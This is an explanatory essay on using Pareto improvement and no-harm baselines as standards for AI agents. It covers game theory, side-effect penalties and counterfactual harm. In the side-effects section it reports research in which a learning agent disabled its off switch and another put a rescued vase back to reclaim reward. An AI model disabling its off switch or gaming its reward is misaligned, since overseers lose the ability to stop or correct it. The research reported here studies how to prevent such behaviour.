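# Pareto improvement as a standard of responsible behaviour for AI agents, and its limits

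## Agents, payoffs and the meaning of a Pareto improvement

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and leaves nobody worse off. The term, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), belongs to welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges policies and outcomes by how well people fare under them. Economists use it to compare states of affairs, such as two ways of dividing the same stock of food. Researchers who build artificial agents have borrowed it as a standard of behaviour. In its simplest form, the standard permits an agent to pursue a gain for itself or for whoever it works for, provided nobody else ends up worse off.

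Most of the problems come from this step away from the economist's idea, even though it looks small. To explain why, we need a few definitions and one game with four outcomes.

### Agents and principals

An agent here is any person or system that chooses actions and receives payoffs from what happens. A shopper is an agent, and so is a program that buys and sells shares. Software agents usually act for somebody else, and economics already has a word for that somebody: the principal. An employer is the principal of an employee. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the same vocabulary to groups of language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in which one model splits up a task and passes the pieces to others. The model doing the work has information that its supervisor lacks, such as the documents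 it has read along the way, and it may pursue aims that nobody gave it. Economists call the result agency loss, a gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the outcome the principal gets. (In Rauba and colleagues' treatment a supervising model can itself be a principal. Below, the principal is always the person or organisation at the top of the chain.)

Even if every AI agent did exactly what its principal wanted, agents could still come into conflict, because their principals may want incompatible things. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), who expect interactions between AI agents to become common, make this point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of how those interactions can go wrong. Loyalty to a principal therefore doesn't determine how an agent should treat everyone else. A Pareto standard is one possible answer.

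The standard also depends on who counts as "everyone". When a customer's purchasing agent haggles with a shop's sales agent, it would be odd to count the two programs among the parties who might end up worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), which restates the economic definition of efficiency for economies that include AI, counts only entities that have a welfare of their own, and links each AI delegate to the welfare-bearing principal it serves. The definition allows for artificial systems with a welfare of their own, if any exist. For ordinary software, "the agent's payoff" is shorthand for how well its principal fares.

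### Payoffs

A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one agent or person, and it need not be money. In CORE Econ's *Evaluating outcomes*, part of an introductory economics textbook, people are better off with one allocation than another if they prefer it, regardless of how it affects their income.

The usual way to turn preferences into numbers comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and *AI and the Sense of Self* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2022) describes it briefly. A person who prefers A to B and B to C chooses between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. If A has a payoff of 1 and C a payoff of 0, the payoff of B is the value of *p* at which the person is indifferent between the two options, so someone who is indifferent at *p* = 0.7 gives B a payoff of 0.7.

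The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, however. If C is set at 20 and A at 120, B becomes 90, and the numbers still represent exactly the same preferences. It therefore makes no sense to say that a person with a payoff of 90 is doing better than a person with a payoff of 0.7, or to add the two figures, without some further way of putting both people on the same scale. Pareto comparisons do not need a common scale, because they only compare a person's payoff in one outcome with that same person's payoff in another.

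### The definitions in symbols

A game consists of some players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions they might choose. Each combination is an outcome. Write $u_i(a)$ for player $i$'s payoff in outcome $a$. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, distinguish two ways in which an alternative $a'$ can improve on $a$:

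- $a'$ is a weak Pareto improvement on $a$ if $u_i(a') \geq u_i(a)$ for every player $i$.
- $a'$ is a strict Pareto improvement on $a$ if, in addition, $u_j(a') > u_j(a)$ for at least one player $j$.

Every outcome is a weak Pareto improvement on itself. From here on, "Pareto improvement" without an adjective means the strict version, which requires that at least one party gains and none loses.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal within a set of outcomes if the set contains no strict Pareto improvement on it. The set is normally whatever is feasible, so an outcome can stop being optimal when someone finds a new option. The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. For two players, it can be drawn on a graph with one player's payoff on each axis. Improvements on a point lie above it, to its right, or both, so the frontier consists of the points with no feasible outcomes in those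 directions. Pareto-optimal outcomes have other names, especially in mathematics and engineering. Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, lists "efficient", "noninferior", "nondominated" and "admissible".

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example of a game that goes wrong is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will do. These are the payoffs that Srinivasa and Deshmukh use, with A's first in each cell:

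| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A defects** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 6 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in either case, and B's payoffs are the same. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 6 if they had cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. A player who switches from it to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, either player can raise its payoff from 6 to 10 by defecting, and if only one player defects, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too.

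Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 6, so mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal because every other outcome leaves at least one player with less than 6. The two outcomes in which only one player defects are also Pareto-optimal, because the defector gets 10 and would get less in any other outcome. Self-interest thus leads the players to the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. CORE Econ finds the same pattern in a version with two farmers, who choose between a mild form of pest control and a toxic pesticide.

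An outcome can be Pareto-optimal without being a Pareto improvement on one that is not. The outcome that gives A 10 and B 0 is Pareto-optimal, and mutual defection, which gives each of them 1, is not. Yet moving from mutual defection to that outcome is not a Pareto improvement, because B loses. This distinction matters when writing instructions for an agent. An agent told to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes could comply by exploiting a cooperator, whereas an agent told to make only Pareto improvements could not move the pair from mutual defection to exploitation.

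Srinivasa and Deshmukh define Pareto optimality differently from the textbook. They call a state Pareto-optimal if no agent can raise its payoff by changing its choice without lowering somebody else's. This covers only one agent moving alone, while the definition above compares whole outcomes, however many agents have to move to get from one to the other. Under their wording, all four outcomes of the game are Pareto-optimal, even mutual defection, because neither player can gain by switching from it. They presumably did not intend this, since they use Pareto optimality to argue that consideration for others can lead to cooperation. Still, their wording fits the situation of a single agent deciding what to do, which can change only its own choice.

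### Where the idea comes from, and its appeal

Pareto favoured free markets, and in the 1890s he set out to prove that free competition gives a society the greatest possible satisfaction, which he called "ophelimity". Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, describes his successive attempts. The first, in 1894, converted different people's satisfactions into quantities of a single good and added them up. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions are different kinds of quantity and cannot be added together. Pareto reworked the proof, and by his *Manual of Political Economy* of 1906 he had the definition still used today: a society is at its maximum when any small move away from its position benefits some members and harms others. But he could not use this criterion to show, as he had hoped, that private property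 with free competition was better than a collectivist economy. The name came later, and Ehrgott traces the phrase Pareto "optimum" to a 1950 book by the economist I. M. D. Little.

Much of the criterion's appeal is that it doesn't add up different people's satisfactions. If all of B's payoffs in the dilemma above are tripled, B's preferences and every Pareto comparison stay the same, but ranking outcomes by their total now puts B's lone defection (30) above mutual cooperation (24). When the criterion does yield a verdict, it is also hard to dispute. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on systems that make decisions for several agents at once, gives an example in which one decision has costs of 1 and 2 for two agents, and another has a cost of 3 for each. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, is 1/6 for the first decision and 0 for the second, so a system that minimised the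 index would pick the second, even though it is worse for both agents.

But the criterion cannot settle most real disputes. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts an exchange over Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had protected landlords' incomes by keeping out foreign grain. Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain might be said to exceed the landlords' loss only if everyone affected was treated as equal in some sense, and Lionel Robbins held that economists had no justification for treating them that way. The repeal was not a Pareto improvement, because the landlords lost by it, and bringing the laws back would not have been one either. CORE Econ calls the criterion "cautious", which seems about right.

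### From ranking outcomes to judging agents

This caution is probably welcome to designers of artificial agents, who have no obvious authority to decide how much one stranger's loss weighs against another's gain. Srinivasa and Deshmukh describe Pareto optimality as a commonly used construct for fairness in artificial agents. They cite a 2007 paper by Dipyaman Banerjee and Sandip Sen on agents that learn to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 2008 work by Steven De Jong and colleagues on agents that learn human fairness. "Fairness" is an awkward label because payoffs of 10 and 0 also lie on the frontier. Srinivasa and Deshmukh also warn against using Pareto optimality as the sole measure of responsible behaviour.

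Later the same year, Deshmukh and Srinivasa (2022) gave their own definition of responsible behaviour in *Computational Transcendence*. An agent is responsible when it chooses an action that serves collective welfare even though a tempting, irresponsible action would give it a higher payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the responsible choice is to cooperate. They want agents to choose responsibly because an "elastic sense of self" extends their self-interest to other parties, not because a programmer has added a moral constraint.

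The definition depends on some measure of collective welfare, but the choice of measure makes little difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation has the highest total, 12 compared with 10 and 2 for the other outcomes, and splits it equally, so people who favour the highest total and people who favour equal shares would both recommend it. Deshmukh and Srinivasa's other setting, a simulated network in which agents forward one another's messages, separates the standards better. A delivered message is worth 10 to its sender, while forwarding it lowers the payoff of the agent in the middle by a base amount of 1 and earns that agent nothing. Their definition makes forwarding the responsible choice even though it leaves the forwarding agent worse off. Forwarding is therefore not a Pareto improvement on dropping the message, because a Pareto improvement leaves no party worse off.

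The sender's side of the same case is less clear. In the simulation, a dropped message lowers its sender's payoff by 10. The agent that dropped the message plainly left the sender worse off than delivery would have, but perhaps no worse off than if that agent had never existed in the network. A rule against leaving others worse off has no definite content until somebody specifies what outcome to compare against.

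Even with that settled, a standard that accepts 10 for one player and 0 for the other may be unfair. It is also unclear whether an agent that competes for its principal can follow such a standard at all. If two agents bid for the same contract, one wins at the other's expense, and in a game where the payoffs always add up to the same total, no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other.

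## The rule for a single agent: worse off than what?

It takes only one formula to turn the ranking of outcomes into a rule of conduct. Suppose agent $i$ has to choose an action $a_i$ while everybody else does $a_{-i}$. Give every other party $j$ a number $b_j$, its baseline. The no-harm rule is then a constrained choice:

$$\max_{a_i}\; u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_j(a_i, a_{-i}) \geq b_j \ \text{ for every } j \neq i$$

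In words, the agent gets as much as it can for itself or its principal, using only actions that leave everyone else at or above their baselines. Almost all of the moral content is in the baselines $b_j$, which the formula doesn't specify. The rule is also undefined when no available action keeps everyone else at or above their baselines.

O'Brien and Kim (2021), in *Multi-Agent Algorithmic Recourse*, use a constraint of nearly this form. Algorithmic recourse is advice for people whom a model has turned down, for a loan say, on what to change to get a better result. Ordinary recourse considers only the person asking. O'Brien and Kim add the condition that nobody else's predicted result may fall below its present value, which makes the status quo the baseline. (They look for the cheapest change that meets the conditions, not the most profitable one. They also call the condition "Pareto efficient",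 although it demands an improvement on the present position and not an optimal outcome.)

O'Brien and Kim tried the condition on 3,294 single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas from experiments by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, whose participants played for money. Ordinary recourse produced 434 recommendations that helped the advised player, all of which hurt the other player and lowered the total. With the no-harm condition, the system made no recommendations. When they required only a higher total, it made 2,860, all of which left the advised player worse off. The payoffs guarantee this pattern, because a silent player always gains by betraying and a betrayer always loses by going silent, so the data determine only how many players there were of each kind. Still, the result fairly illustrates how the rule works in a single agent, where it prevents harm but, in this game, offers no other benefit.

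A rule for a single agent has to be unilateral, like Srinivasa and Deshmukh's wording of Pareto optimality. Two agents could therefore both obey the no-harm rule and remain at mutual defection, even though both switching to cooperation would be a Pareto improvement.

### Baselines in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two agents, A and B, are in a prisoner's dilemma, and A knows what B is going to do. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. A gets more by defecting whatever B does, so the question is whether the rule allows A to defect.

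| Baseline for B | May A defect against a defector? | May A defect against a cooperator? |
|---|---|---|
| What B would get if A cooperated | No (1 is below 10) | No (0 is below 6) |
| B's security level, 1 | Yes | No (0 is below 1) |
| Status quo after mutual cooperation, 6 | No (1 is below 6) | No (0 is below 6) |
| Status quo after mutual defection, 1 | Yes | No (0 is below 1) |
| Status quo after A has exploited B, 0 | Yes | Yes |
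| A's absence, if not playing is worth 0 | Yes | Yes |

The top row is a bad rule, although it looks like the natural reading of "don't make others worse off". If B defects, A can cooperate and get 0 while B gets 10, or defect and leave both of them with 1. Defecting leaves B 9 points worse off than A's cooperation would, so under this baseline A must cooperate and cannot protect itself. Anyone who knew that A followed this rule would do best by defecting every time, and no principal would want to send such an agent into a negotiation.

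The security level is a much better baseline here. B can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, because defection brings either 10 or 1, while cooperation might bring 0. A may therefore defect against a defector, who still gets 1, but not against a cooperator, who would get 0. An agent maximising its payoff under this constraint cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. Most people would find that behaviour sensible, and the rule produces it without any notion of reciprocity or desert.

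Outside this game I would not trust it, though — or rather, nobody should.

 

The rule protects B only down to its security level. If A also had an action that gave A 7 and B 1 whatever B did, A could reduce a cooperating B's payoff from 6 to 1 without breaking the rule. B's security level also depends on the worst that others can do to it. If A could destroy everything B owns, B could no longer guarantee itself anything, so the rule would stop constraining A when A could do the most harm.

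In the status quo rows, what A is allowed to do depends on what happened in the previous round. A is not allowed to retaliate after a round of mutual cooperation, but is allowed to keep exploiting B after a round in which it has already done so.

Inaction isn't in the table because the game has no move called "do nothing". In O'Brien and Kim's version, two prisoners can betray each other to the police. Cooperating means staying silent, so an inaction baseline is the same as the top row. In the message-forwarding network of Deshmukh and Srinivasa, doing nothing means dropping the message, which is the uncooperative choice. The absence baseline needs B's payoff without any game, which isn't in the table either. If that payoff is 0, an exploited cooperator is no worse off than in A's absence. If it is 1, the verdicts match those of the security level.

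The remaining baseline is what B has a right to. One might hold that a defector has no claim to the 10 it hoped for, while a cooperator has a claim not to be cheated. This baseline gives the same verdicts as the security level, and for reasons we could give B, but it requires a theory of rights.

### Starting state and inaction

Researchers in AI safety ran into the same choices while trying to stop learning agents from doing damage that nobody had thought to prohibit. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A robot that earns reward for crossing a room quickly may learn to walk through a vase. The usual remedy is a penalty in place of a strict constraint. In the notation above, the agent maximises something like

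$$u_i - \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} \max(0,\; b_j - u_j)$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much a shortfall below the baseline counts. With a very large $\lambda$ the penalty behaves like the constraint. It has the advantage of always giving an answer, even if somebody must lose. The price is that one party's shortfall now trades off against another's gain, so their payoffs need a common scale, which the strict rule avoids.

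*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates the baseline from the measure of deviation and tests combinations of the two in small grid worlds. Its main measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state from its current state, compared with the baseline state. Smashing a vase, for example, puts every state with the vase intact out of reach. The measure uses the agent's own lost options as a proxy for damage in general.

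Krakovna and colleagues set one of their grids in a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. When the relative reachability penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt, because the penalty counted eating it as an irreversible change from that state. They call this interference. An inaction baseline avoids it because the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

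Using inaction as the baseline causes a different failure. In one grid environment, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would smash it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With several of the measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. To remove this incentive for the agent to undo its own good work, Krakovna and colleagues compare each state with the one that would have followed if the agent had been idle for the latest step only. They also run both versions forward with the agent idle, to catch delayed effects. This stepwise baseline avoided both failures with every measure they tried.

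The failures are more convincing than the successes, because Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for each penalty and grid that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted, which a real designer would not have. They also point out a flaw in the stepwise baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, the car would crash if the agent did nothing for a moment, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. "Follow the road" would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define without knowing the task.

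Another of their results is directly relevant to the no-harm rule, which counts losses and ignores gains. In a grid with an off switch, and with inaction as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability penalties counted only losses, but not when it was penalised for any change, good or bad. Presumably disabling the switch took no options away from the agent, so there was no loss to count. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed this family of methods in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* and concluded that important challenges remained.

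Starting-state baselines are still in use. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines harm to the person who deploys an agent as a fall in that person's utility below its starting level, caused by one of the agent's actions. Suppose an agent sells its owner's shares halfway through a market crash. The owner ends up below the starting level, and the sale helped determine the size of the loss, but it also prevented a larger one. Whether the sale counts as harm depends on how one reads "caused".

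All of these penalties need a stand-in for other people's interests. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) puts those interests directly into the reward. The agent has estimates of how well others can expect to do from any state where it might finish. One version of the reward counts, for each estimate $V$, the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s'$ is the final state and $s_0$ the initial one, so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start and gains nothing for leaving them better off.

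Suppose several agents will want to play with a doll, and the first has to decide where to leave it. If the agent maximises the others' average prospects, it moves the doll closer to most of them. If it instead avoids lowering any of their prospects, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would hurt one of them.

In another experiment, two agents each have to build a box, and they share the only key to the factory. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues varied the weight that the first agent put on the second agent's reward. With almost no weight, the first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Above a weight of about 0.011, the first agent returned the key, and they scored −25 and −33 respectively. Above 1, it let the second agent go first, and they scored −33 and −25. The lower threshold is about 1/90 because returning the key lowers the first agent's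 score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90.

This experiment rewarded help as well as penalising harm, so it doesn't test the no-harm rule, but we can use its scores to work out what the rule would require. The second agent would probably score −25 with the grid to itself. A score of −33 would leave it worse off than that baseline, so the first agent would have to wait its turn, even though the total is −58 either way. A security-level baseline might well allow the first agent to take the key if the second agent had no way of reaching it first.

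### The agent's absence

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the absence baseline its best-known defence in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tries to derive morality from a bargain among self-interested people. A bargain needs a starting point, and Gauthier did not want it to include what people had gained by force. He adapted John Locke's proviso that people who take land from the commons must leave enough and as good for others. Robert Nozick had already recast the proviso as a ban on making others worse off. Gauthier's version forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens somebody else's.

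For Gauthier, an agent worsens someone's situation by leaving them worse off than they could have expected to be in the agent's absence. Pushing a stranger into the water therefore worsens the stranger's situation, but failing to rescue a stranger who is already drowning does not. Gauthier also allows people to worsen another's situation when they must do so to avoid worsening their own. This makes his proviso laxer than the formula at the start of this section, which has no such exception and can permit self-protection only through the choice of baseline.

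An obvious objection is that the proviso requires too little. Gauthier accepted that a rich man may feast while a poor woman starves at his gate, since she would be no better off if he didn't exist. Critics have also asked why the strong should accept the proviso. The economist James Buchanan had let bargaining start from whatever distribution results when people are free to prey on one another, and anyone who gains from predation gives up an advantage by starting anywhere else. Gauthier answered that people will not willingly keep an agreement that rests on past coercion. That may be true of some people, but the weaker party could still have good reason to keep a bad bargain if the alternative is a return to force.

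G. A. Cohen raised a different objection to Nozick, which also applies to AI agents. Comparing a person's situation with a single alternative, such as one where nobody owns the land, leaves out all the other arrangements under which that person might have done better. Similarly, if an agent were absent, something else might have taken its place, such as a better or worse agent.

The rule is easier to test in self-driving cars. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) penalised a simulated car for leaving a human driver worse off than the driver would have been in an alternative situation. They tried three alternatives: the car is not on the road, the car does everything it can to help the driver, or the car carries on as it was. All three gave the same result for a lane change. As the weight on courtesy increased, the car left a larger gap when it merged, or merged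 behind the human driver.

In runs that differed only in the baseline, a car coming straight on from the left behaved differently towards a human driver who wanted to turn right across its path. When the baseline was no car at all, the driver could have turned at once, so the car braked and gave way. It did the same when the baseline was a fully helpful car. When the baseline was a car that kept its speed, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car counted as causing no inconvenience and went first.

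If two cars both followed a strict version of the absence rule, neither would have a permissible move at such a junction. Each would have to leave the other as well off as on an empty road, and they can't both go first. Waiting doesn't help, because a stationary car can still be in the way. Traffic law avoids the problem by assigning a right of way, so the baseline is what each driver is entitled to.

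Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive like this. They took 153 recorded lane changes from a Californian motorway and fitted two models to 100 of them, one with a courtesy term and one without. On the other 53, the model with the courtesy term predicted trajectories closer to the real ones. This is reasonable evidence that drivers care whether they inconvenience others, but it doesn't show which baseline they have in mind or how to treat several people at once. In one simulation, a car with a high weight on courtesy reversed to block a third vehicle so that the driver its courtesy term covered could pass.

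### Harm to a particular person

The comparison so far has been between two situations as a whole. A stricter approach is to compare what happens to each person with what would have happened to that person otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the difference with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

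Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected shortfall in a person's utility compared with what the same person would have had under a default action $\bar a$:

$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\bar a} - U_a)\big]$$

Benefit is the same expression as harm with the two utilities swapped. Benefit minus harm equals the ordinary gain in expected utility, so an agent that maximises expected utility accepts any harm that an equal benefit offsets. To make the agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from the person's utility. This is the earlier penalty formula with a separate baseline for each individual.

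Richens and colleagues applied their definition of harm to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no treatment as the default. Lowering the dose from the most effective level could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the benefit to symptoms by only 2%. This result comes from a fitted model rather than a trial, but it suggests that near the optimum a small gain in benefit can bring a large increase in harm. They also prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any objective based only on outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment. To avoid such actions, an agent needs a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, which it cannot get from data on outcomes alone.

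Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to using a default action. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor took the default action, so the formula gives a harm of zero. They instead use a default level of utility, and define an action as harming someone if it causes an outcome that falls below that level and is worse for them than some alternative outcome.

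The default level separates harming from failing to help. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, he hasn't harmed Robin, who would have been better off with the clubs but had no reason to expect them. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received a set every season, the default is that he gets one, and Batman has harmed him. Failing to tip a waiter harms the waiter in the United States but probably doesn't in much of Europe. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, and they regard the resulting disagreements as a feature of the definition. That seems right as a description of how people argue about harm, but it's less helpful to somebody who has to program an agent.

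Beckers and colleagues' account of causation also addresses a problem with the inaction baseline, which on its own would let an agent excuse any damage that somebody else was about to do. Suppose a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp moments before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The refugees are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing, yet it plainly harmed them. The account lets us hold some actual facts fixed while varying the action. The rebels did not in fact kill anyone, and if we hold that fixed, the refugees live when the drone doesn't bomb.

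Even with an agreed default, the verdict also depends on which options the model includes. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary vehicle and steers into a safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. Suppose Bob's utility is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the vehicle, and 1 if he is uninjured, and that the default is also 1. If the car can only hit the fence or carry on, both options leave Bob below the default. The car harms him, but not in the stronger sense they call strict harm, because the alternative was worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If that option belongs in the model, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

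Richens and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that the rival definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is intractable except for simple models. It could not handle their drug example, where doses and outcomes vary continuously.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three tuberculosis treatments where, compared in pairs, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They recommend ranking treatments by expected utility instead. A simpler example, not theirs, shows how counting the people harmed can produce such a circle. A third of patients do best on A, then B, then C; another third on B, then C, then A; and the rest on C, then A, then B. Replacing A with B makes two thirds of the patients worse off, as does replacing B with C or C with A.

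The circle arises only if the baseline changes with each comparison. If every treatment is measured against the same default, each has a single harm score, and ranking them by score can't produce a circle. This matters for *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which brings individual harm into reinforcement learning but compares actions in pairs. Its harm rate is the share of people who do worse under an action than they would have under an alternative that is worse on average.

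Fixing the default also stops people from gaming it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes to charge for an agent's actions by comparing them with a safe default, the action that serves the same purpose while committing the outside world to as little as possible. A contract sets the default in advance, so the operator can't choose one afterwards to minimise the charge.

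Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on whose causal model is used to judge it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a measure of harm relative to an AI system's own model of the world. An agent with a mistaken model could follow the no-harm rule according to that model and still leave people worse off.

### When the baseline contains an injustice

O'Brien and Kim open with a case meant to support their constraint. One prisoner has stayed silent and the other has betrayed him, so the silent prisoner gets 1 year off his sentence and the betrayer gets 10. If the silent prisoner also betrays, each gets 3.5 years off. Ordinary recourse recommends this, and O'Brien and Kim object that it makes the other prisoner worse off and lowers the total reduction from 11 years to 7. But the other prisoner gets 10 years off only because he betrayed a partner who stayed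 silent. A status quo baseline takes that gain as given, so the constraint requires the victim to keep providing it by staying silent.

The main objection to using the status quo as the baseline is that it protects any injustice it contains, because correcting the injustice makes somebody worse off. An agent acting for a customer whom a company has overcharged could not ask for a refund, since the company would lose money by paying it. Gauthier makes a similar point with a story about masters who offer to free their slaves in return for continued service. The bargain is a Pareto improvement, since the masters save the cost of coercion and the slaves are no longer whipped, but it is still a bad one for people who should never have been slaves.

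Security-level and absence baselines deal with part of the problem, since both let the silent prisoner stop cooperating as long as the betrayer could not have secured the 10 years without him. But they don't help when the injustice has nothing to do with the agent. Suppose a bank's software agent detects a thief and freezes the stolen money in his account. The thief is worse off than he was before, than if the agent had done nothing, and than if the bank had never installed it. Only a baseline of entitlements lets the agent freeze the account, and whoever writes that baseline has to decide which holdings are legitimate.

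## Prospects: risk, differing beliefs and private information

A bank that freezes a thief's account knows how this will affect him. Agents often know much less about the effects of their actions, so the no-harm rule protects people's prospects, meaning the payoffs they might get and the probability of each. To apply the rule, we have to decide when to check for harm and whose probabilities to use.

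### Before or after the outcome

Suppose an action gives the agent a payoff of 1 and has an equal chance of leaving another person, Carol, 10 above her baseline or 8 below it. Her expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if it is made before the uncertainty resolves and *ex post* if it is made afterwards. The action passes the no-harm rule ex ante because Carol's expected gain is positive, but there is a 50% chance that it harms her ex post.

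If $s$ stands for everything the agent doesn't know, the two versions of the constraint are:

- ex ante: $\mathbb{E}[u_j(a,s)] \geq \mathbb{E}[b_j(s)]$
- ex post: $u_j(a,s) \geq b_j(s)$ for every possible $s$

The ex ante version is less reckless than it looks, because payoffs derived from choices between lotteries, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, already reflect how much a person dislikes risk. If the 10 and the 8 are payoffs in this sense, Carol would take the gamble herself. But an agent is more likely to have estimates in money, and many people would turn down an even chance of winning £10,000 or losing £8,000. An agent that averaged the money would impose on Carol a gamble she might well refuse.

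The harm-averse formula of Richens and colleagues is a possible compromise. Carol's expected harm is 4, so the formula lowers her expected gain from 1 to 1 − 4λ, and the action counts as bad for her whenever λ is above 1/4.

A strict ex post rule would forbid almost everything, including driving a van down a street. Suppose a software update gives each of a million users a benefit worth 0.01, but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing any given user a loss of 100. Each user's expected gain is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, so everyone gains ex ante. On average, though, ten users will lose, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. The strict rule forbids the update because someone might lose, and would still forbid it if the risk to each user were one in a trillion.

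An obvious repair is to permit harm with a probability of at most some small ε. Someone then has to decide whether the limit applies to each person or to the whole group. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the update passes if the limit is on each user's risk and fails if it is on the chance that anyone loses. A limit per person lets an agent harm any number of people as long as each person's risk stays within ε, while a limit for the group rules out most useful large-scale actions. The limit should presumably also be lower for a broken leg than for a wasted minute, which requires a way to rank harms by seriousness.

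The verdict also depends on what counts as one action. An agent that is allowed to run a 0.1% risk each time, and does so 1,000 times with the same person, has a 63% chance of harming her at least once. Adding up gains and losses over a long period can instead make a net loss less likely. If the agent repeated Carol's gamble 100 times and her payoffs added up, she would finish below her baseline only about 14% of the time. A threshold can't replace the ex ante test, because on its own it would let an agent expose people to small risks and give them nothing in return.

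Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, discusses a school of economists who accept Pareto comparisons between outcomes but reject them between uncertain prospects. Its critics reply that outcomes are never final. A new job is the outcome of an application, but it is also a prospect, with its own chances of promotion and dismissal. Mongin finds this objection powerful, and it applies equally to an ex post no-harm rule, which needs a date for assessing harm when no date is definitively "afterwards".

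### Bets between people who disagree

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, consider two people who, unlike Carol and the agent, disagree about the odds. Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. Neither minds risk. If they bet their dollars on the price, each expects to end up with 2/3 × $2, or about $1.33. By their own beliefs, the bet is an ex ante Pareto improvement. Yet it only moves money between them, and one of them will end up a dollar worse off.

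The same equations describe two people who each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas, and the other has the opposite taste. When each gives up the fruit they like less for the one they like more, both really are better off. Gilboa and colleagues point out that this differs from Ann and Bill's case because tastes can't be mistaken, while Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil.

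Mongin (1997) calls agreement for conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity". In his example, everyone in a poor country with old traditions wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away the traditional way of life. The rest want to keep that way of life, and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without threatening it. Mongin argues that a preference is not in itself a reason for an outsider to act, since people may not have thought about the consequences. The outsider has to look at their reasons, which here conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the unanimous vote doesn't settle the matter.

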